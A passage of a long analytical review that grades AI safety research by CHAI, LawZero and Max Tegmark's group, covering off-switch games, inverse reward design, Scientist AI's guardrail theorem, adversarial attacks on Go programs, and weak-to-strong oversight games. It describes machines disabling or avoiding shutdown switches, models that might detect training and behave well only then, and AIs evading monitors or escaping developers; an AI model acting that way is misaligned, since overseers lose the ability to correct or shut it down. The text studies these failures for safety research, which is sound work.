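The result clearly reaches step two, because other researchers have reworked it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon used a different approach and also concluded that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the original game as a special case, but its machine asks for permission because of rewards it learns rather than uncertainty built into it.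 The original paper includes no experiment with a trained system.

### When the robot stops deferring

The robot waits because it is uncertain, so its reason to wait weakens as it learns. In the table, the stakes stay at +10 or −20, and only the robot's confidence that the plan is good changes.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if the human's error rate is below |
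|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in the same paper that a robot that is completely certain will wait only for a human who never errs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was working on such problems years before CHAI opened, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, their objections give it no new information, and it acts on its own estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related limit of their model, in which the robot's only source of information about U is the human's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

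One reply is that people have no reason to switch off a machine that has correctly learned what they want. If a robot is justifiably 99.9% confident and a person has a 1% error rate, overriding her serves her better by her own standards. But the robot would also override her if its confidence came from a programming mistake, which is the case an off switch is meant for.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, works through an example of such a mistake. The machine has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a certain large loss as a large gain. Independently, there is a 50% chance that the human's preferences make the error matter. In the resulting 5% of cases, the machine takes an action worth −50 to her, whatever she tells it, which contributes −2.5 to her average outcome. The most she can gain in any other case is 2, so the average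 is negative whatever she does. Giving her a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates only a benefit from carrying on.

Carey then had the machine obey shutdown commands without weighing them up. The human could now score 1 when the machine worked and 0 when it didn't, or 0.9 on average. This also failed if the machine found a way to avoid situations in which she could press the button. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown caused other problems. If the reward was large enough, the machine shut down when nothing was wrong. If the reward exactly offset what it lost by stopping, it still avoided the button when it could gain even slightly by doing so.

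Carey chose the probabilities and losses to illustrate the problem, so they don't measure how often real machines would fail. His example shows that the off-switch theorem gives no protection against some ordinary bugs. The faulty machine's set of possible reward functions leaves out the correct one, so no amount of evidence can lead the machine to it. Carey called the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and asked for a small, separately verified module that could override the rest of the system. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, so his paper criticises the limits of the theorem rather than the whole approach.

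A machine can also be impossible to correct even if it has no bug and is uncertain about what the human wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, so she puts her block at the side. A person building the other shape would be equally likely to start at the side or on top, so the robot counts her move as two-to-one evidence for the shape she wants. Its probability for that shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one-third, the result is still below one-half, and the robot puts the last block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side, so she gets the wrong shape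 either way.

Their remedy is a robot that assumes the human chooses her moves to be understood. The robot can then identify the first shape from a block at the side, whatever it believed beforehand. The proof covers games in which people can signal every goal without giving anything up, and it assumes a perfectly rational human who signals in the way the robot expects. The method reaches step three because it was tested in a simulation, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report no trial with real people. The method also would not help Carey's machine, which assigns the truth zero probability.

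CHAI has been fairly candid about these problems. Russell admitted in his 2020 report that the off-switch result can fail if the starting assumptions are wrong, and he claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey that the report lists among CHAI's outputs, cites Carey's finding. Russell also draws an unwelcome conclusion in the report from a second CHAI paper, *Should robots be obedient?*. He writes that the best-performing machine is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn, so commercial pressure for efficiency will tend to produce machines that sometimes ignore their users.

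The obvious defence is to give machines broad doubts that never quite disappear. In the off-switch paper, a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company would therefore have to accept a less useful product to make it safer. Nobody has shown how to give a large, general-purpose system the right amount of doubt about everything that matters.

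A more basic objection is that the machine may have nothing definite to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games are built on the assumption that a person has a utility function, and leave the machine uncertain only about which one. If some human values can't be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no such function exists. This weakens the wider programme more than the off-switch result, because the off-switch game needs only a person's verdict on one plan. Benavoli and colleagues have also extended their version of the game to options that a person can't compare.

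### Treating the written objective as evidence

CHAI's work on inverse reward design, which began in 2017, addresses the mistake that engineers make when they write an objective. The machine treats the written objective as a clue to what the engineer wanted, reliable mainly in the situations the engineer had in mind. For each possible true objective, it asks how likely an engineer with that aim would have been to write those words for that setting:

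P(true objective | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | true objective, setting) × P(true objective)

If an engineer designs a robot to cross grass and dirt without thinking about lava, the written objective will contain no penalty for lava, and a standard robot would walk straight through it. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that the engineer would have written the same objective whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so it goes around the lava.

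*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the wider field, reports that in experiments the method made it less likely that badly written objectives would cause bad behaviour. That puts the method on step three. It shares the weakness Carey identified, since the machine works only with a given set of possible objectives and can't recover if the right one isn't among them.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

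For years the main practical complaint about assistance games was that nobody could solve large ones. The robot has to plan while keeping track of everything its partner might want, and the computation grows rapidly with the number of possibilities. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a rational human. Even so, most published examples were small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer.

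Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, went far beyond this in *AssistanceZero* (2025), which a grant to CHAI helped fund. They built a game based on Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

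The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because the blocks it placed early in training were usually wrong. In one variation, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant with a separate score might gain by stopping the person from building. Even with this change and a further adjustment, the best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

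The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to plan. In 1,000 simulated games, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. Together they finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% when the simulated person built alone.

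An assistant has to train with a simulated person before it works with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. Assistants trained with simulated people who built almost perfectly did worst, because real players are slower and less predictable. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five players. The result is also evidence about the theory, because several of its proofs assume a rational human.

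They then recruited 16 people. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned by imitation, and with an expert human helper. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

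The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero. The imitation assistant corresponds to the early stages of training a chatbot, and its examples of human assistance came from only nine sessions. Laidlaw and his co-authors didn't compare AssistanceZero with a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because they thought it suited the game poorly. Their larger claim that assistance games could replace this method therefore remains open. The sample of sixteen people was also small, though the gap in ratings was wide.

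The study measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. It came closest to testing control when the assistant built a wall too high. The player broke one block, and the assistant removed the others. The work meets every requirement of step three because it includes public code, a comparison with other methods and a trial with real people. To meet step four, the same effect would have to be shown in the large language models that companies sell, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe that only as future work.

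Two papers from 2026 approach the remaining gap from opposite ends. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, study how well any practical method could do when a person and an assistant play many rounds. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. Their algorithms run in reasonable time, and over many rounds the pair's average score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP equals NP, two classes of computing problem that most experts believe are different.

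The 63% guarantee is a worst case, and a real assistant might do much better. A more important restriction is that the assistant sees the reward after every round. In the original game it never sees the reward, and much of the difficulty of aligning a real system is that nobody can give it a reliable score for what people truly want. The paper belongs on step two, but only provisionally, because outside readers have had only about three months to check it.

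*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) starts from language models instead. The user and the assistant exchange messages, the hidden parameter is what the user wants, expressed in ordinary language, and the assistant has to decide whether a clarifying question is worth asking. The reasoning is the same as in the off-switch game, but the stakes are much lower, since a mistake leads to a poor answer. In the experiments, a second language model simulates the user, and simulated users may be easier to understand than real ones. Such experiments fall between steps three and four until a separate team repeats them.

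### Beating superhuman Go programs

In a 2023 paper, researchers from CHAI and several other organisations tested whether a Go system that is superhuman on average is also reliable. They trained an opponent specifically to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders that a competent human would avoid, not by playing Go well. Other leading programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

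In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend the programs: training on positions built to expose the weakness, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained opponents. Go ought to be an easy case, because the rules are fixed and the programs are far stronger than any human, so the failure is discouraging for systems in messier settings.

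This result fits best between steps three and four of the five-step scale. KataGo is a powerful program that people use, so the experiment is stronger than a toy one, but KataGo is not the kind of general-purpose model that step four requires. The study of defences shares authors with the original, including the CHAI graduate Adam Gleave, so it isn't fully independent. No CHAI result described here ranks higher, but the experiment does not draw on assistance games.

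## What Yoshua Bengio's LawZero has shown so far

LawZero has published a plan for a safer kind of AI, a mathematical argument for part of the plan, and one set of experiments on other organisations' language models, but none of this work tests the plan.

### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out LawZero's plan in February 2025, four months before the institute opened. Bengio and his colleagues share Russell's worry that an AI agent, a system that plans and acts to achieve goals, may escape human control. Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want, while Bengio proposes one that has no goals of its own.

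Scientist AI would form theories about the world and use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. Its designers foresee using it to speed up scientific research, block dangerous actions by AI agents, and help people build more capable AI without relying on agents to do the work. A non-technical overview on LawZero's research page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the range of actions a system can take. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

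Seventeen months after the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal safety argument for one component, the Predictor. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with a broad preference for simple explanations and updating it on all the data. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large set of statements, so a neural network would approximate it. In the paper's sense, a Predictor is honest if its answers depend on the evidence and not on what would happen if people believed them, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken.

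### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. Bengio and his co-authors think such models can pick up human drives, including self-preservation, along with human knowledge. They would therefore relabel the data before training. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs would be labeled as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. In one of their examples, a Flat Earth Society page claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The Predictor would learn that the society made this claim and would have to infer whether it is true.

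Suppose, for example, that a drug is equally likely to be effective or useless, and that an independent laboratory reports success 80% of the time if it is effective and 20% of the time if it is useless. One favourable report raises the probability that the drug works from 50% to 80%, and a second independent one raises it to 94%. The manufacturer would praise the drug in either case, so its advertisement leaves the probability unchanged. The Predictor should learn to treat the advertisement as weak evidence, whereas a model that imitates text learns to write similar advertisements.

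A second network, the Explainer, would suggest unobserved facts that could account for what people said. When someone asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its suggestions. The Predictor then judges how probable each suggestion is. This gives two ways to answer a question, directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two should agree:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here z ranges over the possible explanations. If there is a 40% chance of a storm, and a flight has a 60% chance of being late in a storm and a 5% chance otherwise, then its overall chance of being late is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 27%. A Predictor that answered 40% when asked directly for the chance of a late flight would contradict itself, and the training would penalise it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier models have this consistency without such training. That could show how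 much consistency the training needs to add, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

The hard part is getting a network to interpret "X is true" literally, when it might instead interpret it as "well-informed people would say X". The two meanings agree almost everywhere that people can check, and differ where experts are wrong or nobody knows the answer, which is where a superhuman safety monitor would be most useful. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fit badly with measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions elsewhere in the data. This is plausible, but they concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting a model's latent knowledge. They also list what the relabelling has to achieve but give no finished method for it.

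### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Accurate prediction can itself give a system a reason to interfere with the world. Imagine a forecaster so widely trusted that when it announces that a bank will fail with probability p, depositors react in a way that makes the bank fail with probability p. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the expected error is

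p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9, and 0 for a forecast of 0 or 1. Every forecast is accurate, since the bank fails exactly as often as forecast. But a training process that scored the forecaster on outcomes would favour extreme forecasts, teaching it to push banks towards certain survival or failure even if it had no wish to influence them at the start.

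The proposed training removes this incentive in two ways. First, the Predictor learns from a fixed collection of past data, so nothing that happens after it releases a forecast can reward or punish it. Second, it learns to treat its own announcements as outside events and to answer questions about their effects. If asked how likely the bank is to fail when the system announces 0.5, it should answer 0.5, and for an announcement of 0.9 it should answer 0.9. The training measures how far each answer is from the posterior probability, not from what later happens to the bank. Both answers have zero error, so the training doesn't reward the Predictor for choosing the more extreme one.

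In this example, every forecast would be accurate if published, so something still has to decide which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues give that choice to the scaffold, a separate program whose rules people can read and audit. It could choose the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, or publish nothing. The system as a whole can therefore still influence the bank. The advantage is that the choice follows a written rule rather than a hidden tendency in a neural network, though people have to write a good rule.

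Ordinary management decisions could also bring the incentive back. If LawZero trained ten Predictors and kept the one whose published forecasts had proved most accurate, it would be selecting for the ability to make forecasts come true. This kind of selection is incompatible with the safety argument, but a commercial user comparing forecasting systems would find it natural.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much the answer increases the chance of a harm that its designers have specified. It works with log-odds, written logit(P) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), and withholds the answer if

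logit P(harm | answer released) − logit P(harm | answer withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.02% adds 0.69, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 10% to 11% adds only 0.11 and gets through, although it adds a hundred times as much risk in absolute terms. Designers would therefore need a much lower threshold where the danger is already high.

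Small risks can also accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.4 to the natural log-odds of harm would all pass, but together they would multiply the odds of harm by about 55 if their effects added up. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem but leave budgeting risk across many answers to future work.

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it could let dangerous answers through if the Predictor consistently underestimated harm. The main theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a Predictor.

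### The main theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. The theorem then states that, at every point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

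R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C times the share before training, which is at most R, so the average over the bands is at most C × R. The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once a reader grants the assumption about C. That assumption requires only that C be finite. If C were a billion in the example above, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The safety case therefore depends on the informal reasons for thinking that C and R are small.

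R should be small because serious harm would usually take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the guardrail monitoring a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

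They warn that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The warning matters because mistakes in neural networks often share a cause. A single false belief, such as that a certain style of flattery is harmless, could lead a Predictor to misjudge all 10,000 messages. In the extreme case, the dangerous share would be close to one in a hundred. They note a similar possibility in the appendix, where the rarity can collapse if harmful errors line up with changes that the training barely penalises.

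C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, so nothing in it directly favours dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it does reward.

The safety case rests on several assumptions, none of which the paper tests.

| Assumption in plain words | How the authors suggest checking it |
|---|---|
| Training has no preference between Predictors that differ only in which of several equally likely futures they favour | Hard to check from outside, but the authors hope to build it into the training objective |
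| Training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors at a given level of accuracy (C is small) | See whether anything visible to the training process predicts which equally accurate Predictors are dangerous |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of accuracy (R is small) | Search for them; finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none would not prove it |
| The best explanations of what people say usually involve facts about the world | Inspect the Explainer's suggestions |
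| The Predictor understands statements as people intend them | Try paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
| With more training, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior on the questions it meets in use | Measuring the remaining error is left to future work |
| An ideal Predictor's guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable | Check separately for each harm and each way of using the system |

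A simpler result in the appendix does not rely on the assumption about C. It shows that the finished system is safe if the Predictor eventually matches the posterior and the guardrail would be safe with the posterior's estimates. This result does not cover the imperfect Predictors that training produces along the way, and any real Predictor will be imperfect.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would cover only hidden goals in the Predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, uncoordinated mistakes, attacks on the system, and agents that people build around it. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it doesn't account for hazards that the training data don't reveal.

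The theorem provisionally belongs on step two of the five-step scale because it is recent but has a full proof and an unusually explicit list of assumptions. Scientist AI as a working system is still on step one. LawZero's plain-language summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes these limits fairly carefully, presenting the work as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. But it also quotes Iulian Serban, LawZero's head of research and development, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems, a far stronger claim than an untested design can support.

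### LawZero's papers and its one set of experiments

LawZero has produced at least four papers: three listed on its research page and the July 2026 safety argument, which the page leaves out. The 2025 proposal and the 2026 argument are theoretical, and a third paper, by Fornasiere, Richardson and three co-authors, is a non-technical overview. Only the fourth reports experiments.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal signals of language models in two ways and asked the models about the disturbance. Dropout sets randomly chosen signals to zero and scales up the rest, and developers sometimes use it during training to make models more robust. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to every signal.

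The researchers tested eight models with publicly available weights. Three were Qwen models with 14, 27 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The others were Llama (8 billion), Mistral (24 billion), Gemma (31 billion), Olmo (32 billion) and Seed (36 billion) models. Each test used at least 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which kept the standard error to at most about 1.6 percentage points.

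In the first test, researchers showed a model two sentences, disturbed the signals for one, and asked the model which sentence was affected. Guessing would give 50%. With a strong enough disturbance, every model scored around 80% or more, and most scored 100%. Most reached 90% even when the sentence was only three tokens (words or parts of words) long.

A model might have done well because the disturbance drew it towards one answer. To check this, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. The models answered almost perfectly until the disturbance became very strong. Each model had a range of strengths at which it could find the disturbed sentence and still answer the unrelated question correctly at least 95% of the time. The researchers also tested saved copies of Olmo3.1-32B from different stages of its training.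 The model already scored above chance after the first stage, when it had only learned to predict text, and above 95% after every later stage.

In the second test, models were given one sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the range, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered yes, apparently because a later stage of training had made it less likely to do so when unsure.

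Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as the disturbance grew stronger. Their accuracy also rose this way with synonyms such as "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels. Most of the other models could learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt. The two Qwen models did worse when the researchers swapped the labels, which suggests that they already partly associated each disturbance with its correct label.

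The result matters for safety because a model that detects dropout might use it as a sign of training and behave well only then. Fornasiere and his co-authors call this training awareness. They showed that models can detect dropout when asked about it, but did not show that any model uses it to decide how to behave. Many recent models are also trained without dropout, so they would not have this signal.

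The experiments are careful, and the code is public. They fall between steps three and four of the scale. The researchers themselves have already extended the main finding beyond the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families covered in an earlier version. But all eight models are conventional. The experiments support LawZero's diagnosis of what may go wrong with such models, but they don't test the Predictor, the relabelled data, the new training method or the guardrail.

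### Cost, competition and shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Scientist AI's main weakness is its "safety tax", the performance or money a developer gives up for safety. They expect systems trained this way to be much less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies strong reasons to keep using conventional models even if Scientist AI were perfectly safe.

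Bengio and his co-authors reply that relabelling the data removes no information. They describe a way to recover ordinary next-word predictions from the Predictor's probabilities, so in principle the Predictor should be able to match a language model with the same data and computing power. They also argue that the surrounding program could run searches and use tools, so the whole system could be active while the Predictor stayed passive.

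The reply shows at most that good performance is possible, not that it is affordable. Averaging over many explanations takes extra computation for every answer. The full design calls for training the Predictor from scratch rather than starting with an existing language model, which would make catching up expensive. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the performance claim in practice.

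The drawback would matter less if LawZero sold Scientist AI as a monitor for other companies' agents, since a monitor doesn't have to write software or run a business. But it would still have to interpret the agents' plans well enough to detect dangerous ones. In 2025, computer scientists proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter with much less computing power than the model it guards can reliably catch every harmful request. The July paper doesn't address this result, which is a notable gap because the proposal's most immediate use is as a guardrail.

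Another criticism is that different safety methods may fail for the same reasons, so combining them would give less protection than it seems to. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven general ways of failing and found many overlaps. Scientist AI did comparatively well, as they judged it clearly vulnerable only to the safety tax and free of four of the other weaknesses, including early deception by the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, had five of the seven weaknesses.

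They were unsure about the remaining two, collusion between the monitor and the agent it watches, and very rapid or extreme growth in capability. Such growth could be a problem because goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and even a system without goals could manipulate people or help criminals. LawZero addresses the worry about emerging goals with the training that ignores consequences, and it excludes misuse from its theorem.

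The favourable rating is weaker evidence than it looks. Dung and Mai reasoned that only an agent can be deceptive and that Scientist AI is not an agent. That fairly describes how the design should behave if it works, but the main dispute is whether training would produce a system without goals.

### Funding beside results

Reports put LawZero's launch funding at either $30 million or $40 million. The larger figure is most likely in Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was worth about C$41 million in June 2025. Later donations could also explain part of the difference.

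Thirteen people are listed with a LawZero affiliation on the 2026 experiments, the safety argument or both, which gives a minimum for the number of its research staff. Several others credited on the safety argument work at universities or at Arb Research, a separate organisation.

| Date | Funding | Research published | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Before LawZero's launch | Scientist AI proposal | 13 authors |
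| June 2025 | About US$30 million | No new paper | LawZero grows out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded |
| April 2026 | No new sum | First version of the experiments on disturbed signals | 6 authors, all at LawZero |
| July 2026 | No new sum | Safety argument, without experiments | 16 authors, 10 of them at LawZero |
| September 2026 | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | No new paper | Plans to hire more researchers and open a Berlin office |

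The September commitment is roughly seven times the launch sum, but it is for "up to" that amount, so LawZero could receive less. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* omits "up to" and reports that LawZero has "secured" the full amount. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers and on its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

Young institutes normally have money before results. CHAI also received its first large grant before it had produced anything, and LawZero can't find out whether a new way of training AI works at scale without paying for computers. Public money also suits this project. Dung and Mai suggested in 2025 that governments might be better placed than private companies to fund methods with a high safety tax, because governments face less competitive pressure.

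The size of the new commitment is harder to justify by research alone. LawZero presented it as a sign of "strong confidence in LawZero's technical approach", but the ministers also had other reasons. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned good jobs and domestic capacity, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. These are legitimate aims for a government, but they would apply almost as well to a different AI project in Montreal, so the commitment is weak evidence that Scientist AI will work.

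A fairer complaint is that LawZero has not published a small test of its central idea. The safety argument suggests two that wouldn't need C$300 million, but gives no date for either. Researchers could train an existing language model further on relabelled data with the new objective, then compare it with the original. They could also build toy worlds in which forecasts affect events, as in the bank example, and see whether the Predictor learns to push outcomes to extremes. The lack of a test is a modest failing after sixteen months, and either experiment would do more than another theorem to justify the next instalment of public money.

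## Three other moves: Max Tegmark, Scott Aaronson and Ilya Sutskever

CHAI and LawZero publish enough for outsiders to place their work on the five-step scale. The moves by Tegmark, Aaronson and Sutskever are harder to judge. Tegmark's group publishes regularly, but one of its best-known papers is only indirectly about safety. Aaronson never wrote a paper on his main result, yet two frontier developers now use methods closely related to it. Sutskever's company has raised billions of dollars and published no research.

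### Tegmark: maps inside language models

Tegmark does research at MIT and campaigns through the Future of Life Institute, for example with open letters, and the two are easy to confuse. The affiliation rule used for CHAI's papers separates them fairly well, since it treats papers with an MIT affiliation as research output and excludes open letters. The institute's grants to other scientists, such as Russell, don't count as Tegmark's output either.

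In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether a language model trained only to predict text contains something like a map and a timeline. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of places, people and works, along with news headlines, and recorded the models' internal signals at the end of each name or headline. They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results, to predict a place's coordinates or a date.

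The table gives results for the largest model (70 billion parameters) on names not used to fit the probe. R² is the share of the variation in the true answers that the probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The last two columns give the share of other names whose predicted positions were closer to a name's true position than that name's own prediction was. Lower is better, and random guessing would give 50%.

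| Dataset | Names | R² | Error, familiar groups | Error, whole group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 7% | 16% |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 12% | 19% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 26% | 43% |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 12% | 12% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 11% | 12% |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 18% | 20% |

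A probe can get a high R² even if the model only stores which country each place is in, because the probe can learn where the countries are and put every place at the centre of its own. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country at a time, and did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. For places worldwide, the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong position. They called this weak evidence that the model itself has learned the geography.

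They also found single neurons whose activity tracked place or time. Setting one such neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model to different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. This is stronger evidence than the probes, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the probes for places worldwide and historical figures on static word vectors, a much simpler source of information that involves no language model. Each word's vector is a list of numbers, the same in every context, that summarises which other words it tends to appear near. The vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

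Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, every method ordered the names poorly. Part of Llama-2's remaining lead came from identifying which person or place a name refers to. When Barenholtz used vectors for particular Wikipedia entries, they matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on year of death but not on coordinates.

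The challenge weakens the claim that the model has a map, since a map should also show where places are within a country. It doesn't apply to the experiments on neurons, which Barenholtz left out. It also shows that the original paper lacks the comparison with simpler methods that step three of the scale requires. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of earlier work on word vectors but didn't test word vectors on their own data.

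The measurement itself reaches step four, because Llama-2 was a current model in 2023 and Barenholtz independently reproduced the probe results before disputing what they meant. But knowing where a model stores the location of Paris does not make it safer. The hope is that similar probes will eventually detect something more important, such as lying. Marks and Tegmark worked on probes for truth and falsehood in 2023, but Barenholtz cites two studies in which truth probes failed to generalise in basic ways. The paper on maps would pass only the looser of the two relevance rules applied to CHAI's list.

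It is also unclear how much credit Tegmark's change of field deserves. The acknowledgements list Dimitris Bertsimas and an Open Philanthropy grant as Gurnee's support, but no money from the Future of Life Institute. Earlier in 2023, Gurnee had published a study with Bertsimas and others, but not Tegmark, that used probes to find neurons.

### Tegmark: can a weak AI supervise a strong one?

The group's work on oversight relates much more directly to catastrophic risk. Some researchers hope to control very capable AI by having a trusted system supervise a somewhat stronger one, which would then supervise a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain of supervision would succeed.

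They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to evade it. In Mafia, five villagers look for a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for sabotage in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer. The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

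P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400))

Here E_H and E_G are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard in that game. They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers.

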